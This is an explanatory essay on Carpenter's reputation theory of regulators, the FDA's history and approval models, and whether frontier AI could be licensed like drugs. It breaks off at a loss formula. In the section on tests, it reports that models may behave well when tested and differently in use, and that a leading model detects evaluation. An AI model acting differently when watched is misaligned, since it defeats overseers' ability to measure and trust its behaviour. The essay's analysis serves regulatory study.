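# Daniel Carpenter's theory of bureaucratic reputation and the design of AI regulators

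## Historical studies: how US agencies gained authority through reputation

Daniel Carpenter is a political scientist who holds the Allie S. Freed professorship at Harvard and chairs its government department, according to Harvard University's *Daniel Carpenter* page. Much of his work is about why elected politicians, who control agencies' budgets, choose their leaders and write the laws they work under, let some agencies pursue policies the politicians dislike but control others closely. Carpenter's explanation is that once an agency has a good reputation among enough different groups, overruling it becomes politically damaging. He developed this theory in two long histories. One covers the Post Office and the Departments of Agriculture and the Interior between the Civil War and the late 1920s. The other covers the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell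 a medicine in the United States. Both are relevant to AI regulation because people who propose licenses for the most advanced AI models often base their proposals on the FDA.

*Reputation and Public Administration* (Carpenter and Krause, 2012) defines organizational reputation as a set of beliefs about an agency's capacities, intentions, history and mission, which several audiences hold at once. An audience is any group whose judgement matters to the agency, such as legislators, scientists, firms, courts, reporters or patients. An agency has bureaucratic autonomy when it can act on its own preferences and politicians and organized interests defer to it, even though they would have chosen otherwise. Approval regulation requires a firm to test a product and lets the regulator permit or refuse later steps based on the results. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry deliberately and repeatedly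 turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own, so a single decision that pleases a company is not capture.

### Three departments before 1930

In 1903 the Republican congressman Joseph Cannon denounced on the House floor a plan to move the national forest reserves from the Interior Department to the Agriculture Department, where Gifford Pinchot ran the forestry bureau. By 1905 Cannon was Speaker and arguably the most powerful politician in the country, but Congress passed the transfer anyway. *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (Carpenter 2001) opens with this defeat. In the intervening two years, Pinchot had publicized the bureau's work, persuaded much of the press that nobody else knew forestry as well, and built a coalition that ranged from the General Federation of Women's Clubs and the Sierra Club to western ranchers' organizations. He then charged loggers, miners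 and ranchers fees that Congress had not contemplated when it passed the 1905 act, and Congress mostly did not intervene.

Carpenter writes that agency autonomy lies "less in fiat than in leverage". Congress could have reversed Pinchot at any time, and Carpenter tries to explain why it did not. He gives three conditions for autonomy. First, officials must want something different from what politicians want, since otherwise politicians have nothing to defer to them on. Second, the agency must be able to do something that politicians cannot easily get elsewhere. Third, its reputation must rest on several independent networks, so that no single party, region, class or interest group can bring the agency down by withdrawing support.

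The campaign for postal savings banks shows this sequence. In the early 1890s Congress resisted new postal services, citing the Post Office's operating deficit. Officials reduced the deficit, which removed the objection and earned the department some credit for competence. They also strengthened their ties with newspapers, moral reformers, farmers' organizations and businesses. Many European immigrants already distrusted private banks before the Panic of 1907, and after it postal officials presented a government savings bank as a way to encourage thrift among the poor. When bankers' associations tried to narrow the department's discretion, the Post Office formed an alliance with welfare reformers, journalists and organized farmers, and Congress passed the Postal Savings Act in 1910. The department went on to run savings banks in nearly every post office that offered money orders, and it courted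 immigrant depositors, who then also had a reason to defend it.

The Interior Department looked stronger on paper than either rival because it held vast public lands and paid out billions of dollars in Civil War pensions to people in every state. But on pensions it followed the wishes of congressional Republicans and the Grand Army of the Republic, the veterans' organization, and Congress ignored the department's own proposals. The Reclamation Act of 1902 gave it more than $100 million to spend at its discretion on irrigating the West. Within about a decade its Reclamation Service had squandered the money, and Congress put every project under outside review.

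This comparison shows that neither scientific expertise nor size fully explains how agencies gained authority. The Agriculture Department had a great deal of expertise and was among the smallest departments, while the Post Office had almost none and was far larger. Writing independence into a regulator's statute is not enough to make it strong either. Congress set up the Interstate Commerce Commission outside the departments to regulate railroads. The commission received the job of valuing railroad assets in 1913 but had no usable estimates until 1933, and from 1926 to 1928 it asked Congress every year to relieve it of another task, planning railroad mergers.

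Carpenter drew on more than 50,000 pages of primary documents and data on more than 7,000 civil servants, and he concludes that only the growing belief in these agencies' abilities explains the outcome. That is a strong conclusion to draw from three departments. The political scientist Samuel Kernell disputed the account of the Post Office, and Carpenter replied in 2001, according to Harvard University's *Political Institutions and North American Political History* page. One disagreement was over the closing of small "fourth-class" post offices, which hurt Republican patrons. Carpenter took the closures as a sign of autonomy. According to unsigned reading notes at adambrown.info, Kernell argued that Congress wanted the closures and used the department to hide its own support for them. The notes are a weak source, but the two explanations are hard to tell apart because deference and covert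 instruction can leave similar records.

Carpenter argues that civil service reform, which replaced party patronage with hiring on merit, was not enough to make an agency autonomous. *Strengthening State Capacity*, a statistical study by Aneja and Xu, tracks the reform's gradual spread through post offices in more than 2,700 cities between 1875 and 1905. Reformed offices made fewer delivery errors, had lower unit costs and handled more mail per worker. These findings are consistent with Carpenter's argument, since an agency can provide good service without being autonomous, but they do mean that some of the competence behind the Post Office's good reputation came from a statute.

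### The FDA and its audiences

The FDA's authority goes back to another Agriculture Department campaign. Harvey Wiley, chief of the department's Chemistry Bureau, pressed for a national food and drug law for twenty years while Congress voted it down. He and his staff sent Congress data from their studies, lectured around the country and gathered support from more than a hundred organizations, including the American Medical Association and the Women's Christian Temperance Union. Department officials wrote the act that passed in 1906, and the coalition later defeated attempts to restrict those officials. For three decades, the act let federal officials move against mislabeled or adulterated drugs already on sale, but they could do little before a drug went on sale.

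Carpenter's *Reputation and Power* (2010) continues the agency's history and treats its reputation as both the main source of its power and a limit on it. He divides reputation into four sides and frames them as questions, which are quoted in *Drug Kingpin*, a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology. The performative side is whether the agency gets its decisions right, and the technical side is whether it has the knowledge and methods to do so. The procedural side is whether it follows the steps that law and science prescribe, and the moral side is whether it shows compassion for the people affected and is free from improper influence. Different audiences care about different sides. In Harvard Gazette's *Peering into gearworks of FDA* (2010), Carpenter attributes the general public's trust to a belief that the agency has kept people safe, which is a judgement of its performance,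 while a court reviewing an FDA decision cares more about procedure.

Carpenter describes three forms of power in Pharmaceutical Executive's *Science and Politics at the FDA* (2010). Directive power is the ability to order companies to do things, such as submit to inspection. Gatekeeping power comes from the veto over new drugs. Much of it is invisible, since a company may abandon a promising compound halfway through testing because it expects a refusal, and no newspaper reports the decision. Conceptual power is the ability to shape a field's vocabulary and methods. Carpenter's example is the three-phase sequence of clinical trials, an FDA arrangement that other countries have copied. The veto matters most for an agency with modest resources. In an outline of *Reputation and Power*, Carpenter (2007) observes that the FDA has fewer resources than most agencies and gets its reach over global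 research and medical practice from controlling entry to the world's largest drug market.

Adam Kroetsch, who joined the FDA's drug center in 2008, retells the book's main episodes in Asterisk. In 1937 more than 100 people died after taking elixir of sulfanilamide, a poisonous medicine that its maker had sold without proper testing. FDA staff went to great lengths to recover the remaining bottles from shops and homes. The agency had already been asking for power to approve drugs, and newspapers gave the deaths little space at first, which complicates the usual account that Congress was reacting to them. Most of the victims were African-American men. Public sympathy came when Agriculture Department officials helped write a report that drew attention to the death of a young white girl. The public and then Congress changed their view, and the 1938 Act gave the FDA its gatekeeping power, which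 required a company to satisfy the agency that a drug was safe before selling it.

The FDA's authority expanded a second time in 1962. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had declined to approve thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in other countries. About 20,000 Americans still took it in trials, and a small number of affected children were born. Senator Estes Kefauver was holding hearings on a drug reform bill that the FDA had helped draft, but the bill was failing. His subcommittee leaked Kelsey's story to Morton Mintz of *The Washington Post*, who confirmed it with the agency and published it in July. In August President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal. By October Congress had passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments, which let the FDA regulate drug research and require evidence that drugs work.

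Here the press and the public acted first, while academic experts testified for the reforms. After the statute passed, FDA officials decided what "efficacy" would mean, wrote the trial phases into regulation and insisted on randomized controlled trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance. Some companies had already begun to run such trials, but the agency's demand made them standard. Courts deferred to the agency's decisions, companies made their regulatory affairs departments central to the firm, and foreign governments borrowed the model. Economists and drug makers complained throughout that Americans got new medicines later than Europeans did, but these critics remained divided and did little damage to the agency's reputation.

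In the 1980s, people with AIDS and cancer demanded earlier access to experimental drugs. They objected on moral grounds that the FDA was letting people die while it waited for data. The agency opened "compassionate use" programs for patients with no alternative, and it accepted fewer trials, or outcomes that could be measured sooner than survival. Many historians say that activists forced these changes on the FDA. Carpenter reads them as concessions that the FDA shaped itself, keeping its principles and its veto. Both readings fit the reforms, and choosing between them would require knowing what officials would have done without the protests.

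The FDA's reputation later suffered. Since 1992 companies have paid the agency fees when they submit drugs for review. The fees sped up reviews but raised suspicion about whom the agency served. In 2004 the FDA was criticized for acting slowly on evidence that the painkiller Vioxx caused heart attacks and strokes. The share of Americans who said that the FDA did a good or excellent job of ensuring that drugs were safe and effective fell from 61 percent in 2000 to 36 percent in 2006. The timing suggests that Vioxx contributed, though Vioxx alone cannot account for the whole fall. Companies have reputations too, and Merck's may have influenced the FDA's approval of Vioxx. Carpenter's interviewer at Pharmaceutical Executive, summarizing a passage of his book, said that FDA officials thought highly of Merck's scientific integrity and may have approved the drug partly for that reason, despite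 early warning signs.

### What the archives can establish

Documents are useful for working out how a law came about. Only the files show that a Senate subcommittee planted the thalidomide story when its bill needed help. A table of disasters and statutes would list thalidomide beside the 1962 amendments, and a reader would conclude that the disaster produced the law. The planted story is the best evidence for Carpenter's view that agencies and their allies use a crisis rather than simply receive powers from it.

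Still, the FDA had asked for approval power before 1937 and did not get it until people had died, and the 1962 bill was stuck until Kelsey became famous. The crisis seems to have been necessary in both cases. Reputation may well explain why the new authority went to the FDA and took the form it did, but that is a narrower claim than saying reputation produced the authority. There are also few cases, and each large gain in reputation came with a new statute, so we cannot compare the real FDA with one that had the 1962 law but a poor reputation.

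A theory with four sides of reputation and many audiences also risks explaining any outcome. Kroetsch calls the rapid authorization of COVID vaccines a triumph for the FDA, but it was followed by one of the sharpest drops in the agency's reputation. A defender of the theory could say that scientists judged the agency's performance while part of the public judged something else. That may be true, but it is a prediction only if someone says in advance which audience will prevail.

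### Reputation and democratic control

Carpenter's theory describes how unelected officials come to prevail over elected ones, which does not trouble him much. In his 2007 outline, he wrote that one can plausibly hold that a powerful agency in a democracy ought to have a reputation for trust and expertise. Bertelli and Busuioc (2020) are more concerned in *Reputation‐Sourced Authority and the Prospect of Unchecked Bureaucratic Power*. They start from Carpenter's own argument that politicians defer to an agency because overruling it would forfeit benefits that the public credits to it, or because the agency's coalition would hurt them politically for resisting. A legislator who investigates a well-regarded agency therefore suffers politically and gains few votes, so the most powerful agencies may receive the least scrutiny. Limits that Congress writes in advance also weaken, since the agency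 can build a new coalition that displaces the one behind the original law.

Carpenter argues in his 2001 book that the strong reputations he studied rested on real capacity. Bertelli and Busuioc reply that reputations can be undeserved, citing the Financial Services Authority, Britain's banking regulator. Government, industry and foreign regulators admired its light touch until the financial crisis revealed how badly it had underestimated the risks, and the government later abolished it. Their FDA evidence comes from Susan Moffitt's study of the agency's public advisory committees. The committees review the riskiest drugs, which more often develop safety problems later, yet the FDA is less likely to face a congressional hearing when it has consulted its advisers in public. Bertelli and Busuioc interpret this as weakened oversight, but the public meeting may have already served part of a hearing's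 purpose, and we cannot tell from the pattern alone which explanation is right.

Their argument about reversals is stronger. An agency that withdraws a drug admits that approving it was a mistake, so concern for its reputation discourages the agency from withdrawing it. Carpenter makes this point himself, and it is consistent with the slow response to Vioxx.

Carpenter and Krause see cultivating a reputation as fundamental to public administration's role in a democracy. Politicians are among an agency's audiences, and in later work the two describe authority as something agencies and politicians negotiate, rather than an order one gives the other. On this account, an agency that disappoints courts, doctors or patients loses standing and therefore freedom to act, which disciplines it, though slowly. Bertelli and Busuioc answer that diverse audiences need not represent the public. They accept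 a democratic benefit only where the audiences are closer to the voters than the politicians are. The FDA's history gives their worry some support. AIDS patients could organize and press their case, but the people an approved drug will harm next year cannot, because they do not yet know who they are.

### The FDA in 2025 and 2026

Bertelli and Busuioc added that populist politicians are unlikely to respect this kind of authority, because their supporters reward them for defying established institutions. The FDA lost an estimated 15 percent of its staff in 2025, according to Asterisk. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who had openly distrusted the agency, now led its parent department, and the FDA's political leaders overruled career reviewers. Robert Califf, a former commissioner, said the FDA "as we've known it is finished".

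The top post has been unstable since. Commissioner Marty Makary resigned in 2026, and Kyle Diamantas ran the agency temporarily from May. President Trump nominated Heidi Overton in August, but the White House withdrew the nomination in November when support among Senate Republicans wavered (Scripps News, *White House pulls FDA nominee Heidi Overton after wavering support*, 2026). On December 1, Gardner (2026) reported in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner* that Brenner, a former FDA official, would take over from Diamantas, and that some analysts expect no permanent commissioner before Trump's term ends. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*, reported that the agency was still rebuilding its drug and biologics divisions in November and that drug developers found it harder to deal with. In July, Tian, Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, Megan Ranney, Sten Vermund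 and others (2026) argued in *Trust in the FDA is collapsing* that trust built over a century was being lost in two years. Rick Pazdur, formerly the FDA's top oncology official, called the moment a critical juncture in Vinluan's *Former FDA Officials* (2026).

A strong reputation should have protected the FDA from such treatment, so either its reputation was no longer strong or reputation protects agencies less than Carpenter's histories suggest. Kroetsch cites a *New York Times* article that attributes a weakened reputation to years of the agency's own missteps. Kroetsch puts more weight on a general loss of trust in institutions, including the FDA. Both explanations are consistent with Carpenter's theory, but Kroetsch's is more worrying for anyone designing a regulator, because an agency could perform well and still lose its protection.

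In 2010, Carpenter described a milder episode to Pharmaceutical Executive. He said that many talented people had left the FDA under George W. Bush, that others were demoralized, and that the damage would take a long time to repair. He was describing a loss of both capacity and standing, and the FDA is again losing both. Companies still legally need FDA approval to sell a new drug. But the law cannot guarantee that the agency has the experienced reviewers who make a refusal credible. Nor can it make companies expect a competent refusal, which is what leads them to drop weak drugs before applying.

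## Formal models: how a regulator decides when to approve a product

Between 2004 and 2010, Carpenter published three mathematical models, two of them with co-authors, of an agency that must decide whether to approve a product without knowing how good it is. A much simpler calculation shows why an agency that cares about its reputation will be cautious.

### A simplified approval decision

Suppose a regulator gains B when it approves a good product and loses C, in reputation, when it approves a bad one. It neither gains nor loses by refusing a product. If p is the chance that the product is good, the regulator gains on average by approving it when pB > (1 − p)C, or p > C/(B + C).

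The regulator starts with p at 0.5. A good product passes each test with probability 0.9 and a bad one with probability 0.5, and one failure means rejection. Each pass multiplies the odds that the product is good by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. If C is 9 times B, the odds must exceed 9 to 1 for approval. Three passes raise them to 5.8 to 1 and four to 10.5 to 1, so the regulator requires four. It then approves about 6.3 percent of bad products and rejects 34 percent of good ones. If C is 99 times B, it requires eight passes, approving 0.4 percent of bad products and rejecting 57 percent of good ones.

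In Carpenter's usage, approving a bad product is a Type I error and rejecting a good one is a Type II error. C can rise from 9B to 99B simply because the press and Congress punish a bad approval more severely, even if the products and the tests stay the same. This reputational explanation of regulatory caution does not require officials to be lazy or hostile to industry.

Critics of the FDA accept most of this reasoning but object to the result. Henry Miller, a former FDA official who reviewed Carpenter's book in Issues in Science and Technology, argued that a harmful approval can end a regulator's career, while keeping a useful drug from patients is "usually a nonevent". The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Danger of Too Much Caution* quotes Alexander Schmidt, a former FDA commissioner, who could not find one case of a congressional committee investigating a failure to approve a drug.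 He said hearings criticizing approvals were too frequent to count.

On this view, the victims of delay go uncounted because nobody can identify the patients an unavailable drug would have saved. The same article, from a group that campaigns against regulation, puts the number of lives lost to a delay of more than three years in approving misoprostol, a drug for gastric bleeding, at 8,000 to 15,000 a year, but does not explain the estimate. More systematic work includes *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan 2021), which tries to measure the costs of FDA regulation, partly from what followed a 2017 change that lowered barriers to making generic drugs.

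The critics overstate the silence of delay's victims, though. The regulator does respond to some of them, mainly those with money, organization or media coverage. In a 2002 study of FDA review times, Carpenter found that reviews were shorter for drugs treating diseases with wealthier patient organizations and more media coverage. Changes in which party controlled Congress or the presidency made no apparent difference.

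The two errors also don't always trade off at the same rate. If a bad product in the example passed each test only a quarter of the time, two passes would be enough when C is 9 times B. The same 6.3 percent of bad products would get through, but the regulator would lose only 19 percent of the good ones. Better evidence can also come from earlier contact with developers. ITIF's *Streamlining Drug Approvals Without Compromising Safety* (2025) describes a study of the FDA's breakthrough designation, which since 2012 has given developers of promising drugs for serious diseases guidance from senior regulators. The program shortened the time to market without lowering safety standards.

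The example is flawed because the regulator that requires only four passes approves too soon. It approves once approval looks better than refusal, without considering whether another test would be worthwhile. Among 1,000 good products and 1,000 bad ones, requiring eight passes instead of four stops about 59 more bad products and loses about 226 more good ones. That is a net benefit if a bad product really does nine times as much harm as a good one does good. If tests are free, the best number of passes is seven when C is 9 times B and eleven when C is 99 times B. Blame therefore still makes the regulator too cautious, by raising the number of passes it requires from seven to eleven.

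### When to stop waiting

*Protection without Capture* (Carpenter 2004) builds this value of waiting into the regulator's decision. Firms submit drugs at a steady rate and make no other choices. The regulator knows how well each drug works but not its danger, meaning the number of people it can be expected to harm in a given period. Trial results arrive continuously, and the harm they show reflects the true danger plus random noise. At every moment the regulator either approves the drug or keeps watching.

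Approval is final in the model because Carpenter assumes that recalling a drug would not repair the agency's reputation. But the agency cannot wait forever, because patients and companies press for approval.

The best policy is to approve when the estimated danger first falls to a barrier, η(t):

η(t) = δA − S(t)²F″ / 2σ²

A is the political payoff from approval and δ is the rate at which the regulator discounts the future. If the regulator knew the danger exactly, it would approve any drug whose danger was below δA. The second term is what the regulator gains by waiting. S(t) is its remaining uncertainty about the danger, σ is the noise in the trials, and F″ is the curvature of the regulator's value function, which reflects how useful it is to be able to respond as the estimate changes. As results accumulate, S(t) shrinks and the barrier rises towards δA. So a drug has to look much safer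 than δA to be approved early in a review, but only a little safer later. Some drugs never reach the barrier, so they are in effect rejected, although the regulator has no formal power to reject them.

Large firms do better in this model even though no firm has captured the regulator or has political influence over it, at least at first. Part of a drug's danger comes from the firm that makes it, for example from how carefully it runs its factories, and the regulator learns about that from each submission. The regulator is therefore less uncertain about a firm that submits often when it begins that firm's next review. The firm's barrier is higher and its approval comes sooner. This can hold even for a firm whose safety record is worse than average, provided the record is not too bad and approval comes fairly early in the review.

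Large firms also tend to reach new diseases first, and the first drug for a disease has an advantage. Carpenter assumes that patients who have a treatment stop lobbying for another, even if the next one would be better or cheaper. If the first drug cures 60 of every 100 patients, a second drug that is just as good can cure only 24 of the remaining 40, so the regulator has less to gain from approving it. His evidence for the assumption comes from AIDS protesters, who swamped the FDA's headquarters while the drug ddI was under review but took their anger about the price of AZT to the New York Stock Exchange, where they chained themselves to the floor. The first drug usually keeps its advantage when later drugs are modestly better, but loses it if the regulator expects the first drug to cure 10 percent of patients and the second 90 percent.

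The economist George Stigler recommended inferring the real purpose of a regulation from who gains by it. Carpenter replies that "Stigler was wrong", since a neutral regulator would produce many of the same winners. An actual agency may still be captured, and the model allows for this, with a politically influential firm gaining even more from being first. Distinguishing a captured regulator from a neutral one takes more detailed evidence. If familiarity is responsible, the advantage of large firms should shrink once researchers account for how many products each firm has submitted before. If patient pressure is responsible, the advantage of early drugs should depend on how well patients, rather than producers, are organized. *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation* (2010) likewise traces the early advantage to two possible causes, capture and the co-optation of consumers, and tests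 the model on FDA drug reviews.

The regulator in the model also has a perfect memory, but real agencies lose knowledge of particular firms when reviewers leave. Carpenter conjectures that high turnover may hurt large firms less, because their public reputations partly replace the lost knowledge. If he is right, the FDA's recent loss of staff would favor established companies, even if nobody intended it.

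### When firms choose what to submit

The 2004 model leaves out how companies decide what to submit by guessing what the regulator will do, which is why gatekeeping power is so hard to see. Carpenter and Ting's *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (2007) models this behavior as a game between one firm and one regulator. Neither knows the product's true quality, but the firm knows whether the product's early prospects are high or low, while the regulator knows only how common each kind of product is.

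The firm moves first and can test the product, submit it or withdraw it. It can run at most two tests, each of which costs money and has a public result. If the firm submits the product, the regulator accepts or rejects it. Both want good products on the market, but the regulator has a higher standard, perhaps because the public fears a safety disaster. A product with high prospects needs one successful test to meet that standard, while one with low prospects needs two.

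The regulator cannot trust firms to hold back weak products. If firms submitted only strong products, it would approve everything, and firms would then start submitting weak ones. In many cases, it therefore approves some submissions and rejects others with the same record, at a rate that makes a firm with a weak product indifferent between submitting and its next best choice. As a result, the regulator approves some weak products and rejects some strong ones, even though everyone is behaving rationally. The likelihood of each error depends on how long the firm has tested and on its testing costs, which are usually lower for large, experienced firms.

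| | After short testing | After long testing |
|---|---|---|
| Type I error (approving a bad product) | More likely with low testing costs, usually large firms | More likely with high testing costs, usually small firms |
| Type II error (rejecting a good product) | More likely with high testing costs, usually small firms | More likely with low testing costs, usually large firms |

After one successful test, a firm with a weak product can submit it for approval or pay for another test. When tests are cheap, the firm has more reason to test again, so the regulator does not need to reject many early submissions to discourage weak ones. It therefore approves more early submissions, including some for bad products. When tests are expensive, the firm is more tempted to submit at once, so the regulator has to be stricter.

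Long testing reverses this. A firm that fails its first test and then pays for an expensive second one shows confidence in its product. The regulator finds the firm more credible and approves more often, so more bad products get through. Continuing after a failure shows less confidence when tests are cheap. Both patterns have exceptions. For instance, if testing costs so much that every firm with a weak product gives up after an early failure, the regulator can safely approve a product that fails once and then succeeds. An earlier draft, *A Theory of Approval Regulation* (Carpenter and Ting 2004), linked large firms to Type I errors and small firms to Type II errors in general. The published version is more complicated and should replace it.

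Raising the cost of submitting has a steadier effect. It makes a submission more credible, so the regulator approves more often, making more Type I errors and fewer Type II errors. Delay can also be an error. When the regulator starts with a low opinion of products in general, even a firm with a strong product may have to run an unnecessary second test while patients wait.

Carpenter and Ting tested the Type I predictions on FDA decisions. They treated an approval as more likely to be a mistake if the drug's label later needed serious revision, another highly developed country withdrew the drug, or foreign regulators seemed reluctant to allow it. Among larger firms with long development times, the more experienced ones made fewer apparent errors, as the model implies. The evidence for the opposite pattern at short development times was weaker, and the only statistically significant result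 came from 18 drugs. These measures also depend on how drugs turned out, while an error in the model depends on what the firm knew when it submitted the drug.

They did not test the Type II predictions. Most drugs approved abroad eventually reach the American market, and it would be almost impossible to identify good drugs that every country wrongly refused. The critics' complaint that nobody counts the victims of delay also applies to this research.

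### Confidence in the whole market

The third model, in *Approval regulation and endogenous consumer confidence* (Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff 2010), adds consumers. Carpenter and his coauthors wrote the paper while Elizabeth Warren and others were proposing a safety regulator for mortgages and credit cards after the financial crisis. The model starts with the game between firm and regulator. The regulator's standard is higher than the firm's, so the firm has to test more than it would choose to, and the results become public.

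Consumers then choose among the products on the market, using one at a time, learning about it from experience, and switching when it begins to look worse than the best alternative. Because testing is required, they know more about the alternatives before trying them. They therefore switch sooner to better products, and may prefer a tested product to an untested one that looks slightly better at first. They also respond more readily to lower prices, since they have less reason to worry about quality. Approval can thus increase the use of good products even if it barely changes which products are on sale. A cost-benefit study that counts only the injuries prevented would leave out this benefit.

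The result is surprising because the consumers in this model do not dislike risk. It depends on the assumption that abandoning a product is costly. Without that cost, uncertainty can make an unfamiliar product more attractive, because a consumer can try it and go back to a familiar one if it disappoints. A 2009 draft, *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence*, cites some supporting history, including a finding that Americans ate more of the foods that state governments had begun to regulate. Those laws did not require full approval, so they are only a loose test.

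The confidence effect also requires consumers to see the test results and believe them. If consumers think the firm has fooled the regulator or is colluding with it, the effect disappears, although the regulator can still keep bad products out. The authors left some of the costs of approval out of their model and warned that it was not an argument for creating an FDA for finance.

### What the models can and cannot establish

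In these models, an agency has reason to wait even after a product looks acceptable if it cannot undo the damage from a bad approval and its tests are informative. This follows mathematically from the models' assumptions, but a given industry may not fit them. A test may reveal little about the harm people care about, or the product may change after approval, whereas the 2004 model gives each drug one fixed level of danger. Firms can also choose which results to disclose, though Carpenter and Ting assume every result is public.

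Even where the assumptions fit, an agency's behavior does not reveal its motives. A regulator might demand the same eight passes because it fears a congressional hearing or because it believes a bad product would do 99 times as much harm as a good one would do good. To show that the regulator is too cautious, a critic needs a separate estimate of the harm, and a good estimate may not exist for a new kind of product.

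## Comparison with drug regulation: whether frontier AI can be approved like a drug

Proposals to regulate AI like drugs predate today's chatbots. *An FDA for Algorithms* (Tutt, 2017) suggested a federal agency that would have to approve certain complex and dangerous algorithms before anyone could distribute or sell them. Developers would have to show that an algorithm was safe and effective for its intended use. The agency might require driving software to match the per-mile safety record of a typical car in 2012, or it might restrict the software's use by approving it only for highways and penalizing other uses.

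This suits software with one job, but later proposals had to deal with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In May 2023, the AI researcher Gary Marcus asked a U.S. Senate subcommittee for an FDA-like safety review before widespread deployment, according to the transcript in *Senate Hearing 118-037*. Under his proposal, developers would have to persuade outside scientists that a system's benefits outweighed its harms before releasing it, and a monitoring agency could recall it afterwards. At the same hearing, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested licensing both the development and release of models, but only above some threshold of capability.

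The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that FDA-style checks fit particular applications best, because someone can test whether a product does what its seller claims. For the general-purpose models underlying these applications, it recommends compulsory documentation at a minimum and suggests borrowing from how financial regulators treat systemic risk. It takes no position on whether the United States needs a new agency.

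*Certified Safe* (Salvador 2024) proposes that a regulator control both the training and the release of AI models, and it borrows more from the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft than from the FDA. A company would need the regulator's permission before training a model with more than a set amount of computing power. It would first have to estimate how the model's abilities would develop and agree to safety and security measures. During training, the company and the regulator would write a list of requirements and plan experiments to test each one. The company could release the model only if the model met every requirement. Salvador counts writing the list and designing reliable experiments among the plan's major challenges.

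### Six conditions for drug-style approval

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Carson Ezell, then a Harvard student, criticize most talk of an FDA for AI for relying on vague metaphors. They identify six conditions that help drug approval work: an identifiable product, identifiable firms, tests that measure known risks, visible testing, visible development, and an industry structure that supports the other five. They then ask how far frontier AI meets these conditions.

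A drug regulator approves a molecule, which stays the same after approval, but an AI model can change. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, can train it further, and developers can connect it to software that lets it do more. Either change may make the model more dangerous, so a regulator would have to decide how much change makes a new product. Such changes also make it harder to pool evidence. Researchers can combine the experiences of thousands of patients who took the same drug, but an accident involving one modified model may reveal little about another.

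Regulators also know who makes drugs. Development is expensive, patents require a company to come forward, and drug companies have departments for dealing with the FDA. In 2024 the main AI developers were well known too, but Carpenter and Ezell thought rising training costs might leave only a few companies, or more efficient methods might let many small ones compete. Companies that build products on a model often did not train it and may lack the expertise or access to test it properly.

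Two years later, three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the strongest public models. The best models with downloadable weights are Chinese and some months behind. According to a congressional report described in The Record in November 2026, both startups and large companies in America were adopting such models. A regulator could therefore easily find the leading developers, but not everyone who modifies a downloaded model.

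The greatest difference is in the tests. Drug reviewers know to look for liver damage, can measure it, and know what it does to patients, and trials usually involve enough people to estimate how often it happens. The economist Frank Knight described a kind of uncertainty in which people can list the possible events but cannot assign probabilities to them. Carpenter and Ezell think frontier AI also involves deep ambiguity, in which people cannot even complete the list. AI developers use red teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful, but they mostly try what they have already thought of. Financial regulators had the same problem before 2008, when their stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

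Carpenter and Ezell also warned that training might teach a model to behave well in tests and differently in use. Leading models now show signs of detecting when they are being tested, as OpenAI reported of GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. This undermines the assumption in Carpenter's 2004 model that errors in test results are random. If an AI model behaves better whenever it is tested, more tests of the same kind would only make the regulator more confident in a wrong answer.

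Regulators must also be able to check that companies carry out the tests. The FDA keeps track of every drug under study in the United States, and hospitals, funders and outside statisticians also know about the trials. Even so, companies often fail to complete the studies they promise to run after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a review of the new drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled 26 of their 85 commitments and submitted 8 studies for the agency to review.

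That finding concerns studies that came due after the FDA had approved the drug and could no longer veto its release, so it does not show that companies neglect the trials they need for approval. If anything, it suggests that companies comply because of the veto. AI Now similarly concludes that the FDA is much less able to act once a drug is on the market. An AI regulator that relied mainly on monitoring after release would give up its strongest means of enforcement.

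Banking provides a different standard for oversight. American bank regulators see hundreds of indicators about each bank every quarter, and government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. AI developers faced no similar oversight when Carpenter and Ezell wrote. The developers' documentation was inconsistent, and they had commercial reasons not to share it.

Drug companies cannot easily develop drugs in secret because patients usually need a licensed doctor to prescribe a drug and an insurer to pay for it. AI has no such system, but training a frontier model takes so much computing power that the owners of large data centers could detect it. Their ability to detect training would not help with data centers in countries that refuse to cooperate. An unfinished model is also more dangerous than an unfinished drug. Few people would want to steal a failed drug, but someone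 who copies a model's weights can use it immediately. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether companies should need approval before large training runs, as they would under Salvador's plan.

The last condition, industry structure, affects all the others. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval works best in an oligopoly, where a regulator has few firms to watch, though they admit this is unproven. The FDA also depends on doctors, insurers and courts, who can reject or penalize a bad drug the agency has approved. The equivalent professions and legal rules for AI were still at an early stage in 2024.

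### The two greatest obstacles

In their conclusion, Carpenter and Ezell say one of the two greatest obstacles is enforcing strict rules on testing, development and release. The other, "perhaps most important", is that AI has no well-established indicators of catastrophic risk, while drug regulators work with large samples and well-defined harms. Enforcement looks like the easier problem in 2026, at least for American developers, because so few companies are at the frontier. Measuring risk looks harder than it did in 2024 because the results of existing tests have become less trustworthy.

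Carpenter and Ezell write that their argument should not be read as an "impossibility result". Drug regulation took most of a century to develop. Congress created something like a veto over vaccines in 1902, decades before the 1938 and 1962 laws on other drugs. Pharmacology, statistics and clinical trials developed during the same period. European drug regulators were once less strict than the FDA, but many observers now consider them stricter. Carpenter and Ezell hope that milder AI rules, such as requirements to register models and report test results, could produce similar learning.

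The history of drug regulation is only partly reassuring. After the elixir sulfanilamide deaths, Congress could still respond by giving the FDA more power. But Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that it may be hard to recover from the worst AI catastrophes, in which case gradual learning would come too late.

### Estimating losses from events that have not happened

Carpenter's later work tries to improve the measurement of catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose that one group should write detailed stories about AI catastrophes and that another, made up of insurance underwriters, should estimate how likely and how costly each would be. They begin with a standard formula for total losses:

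X(t) = Σ Zᵢ, for i = 1 to N(t)

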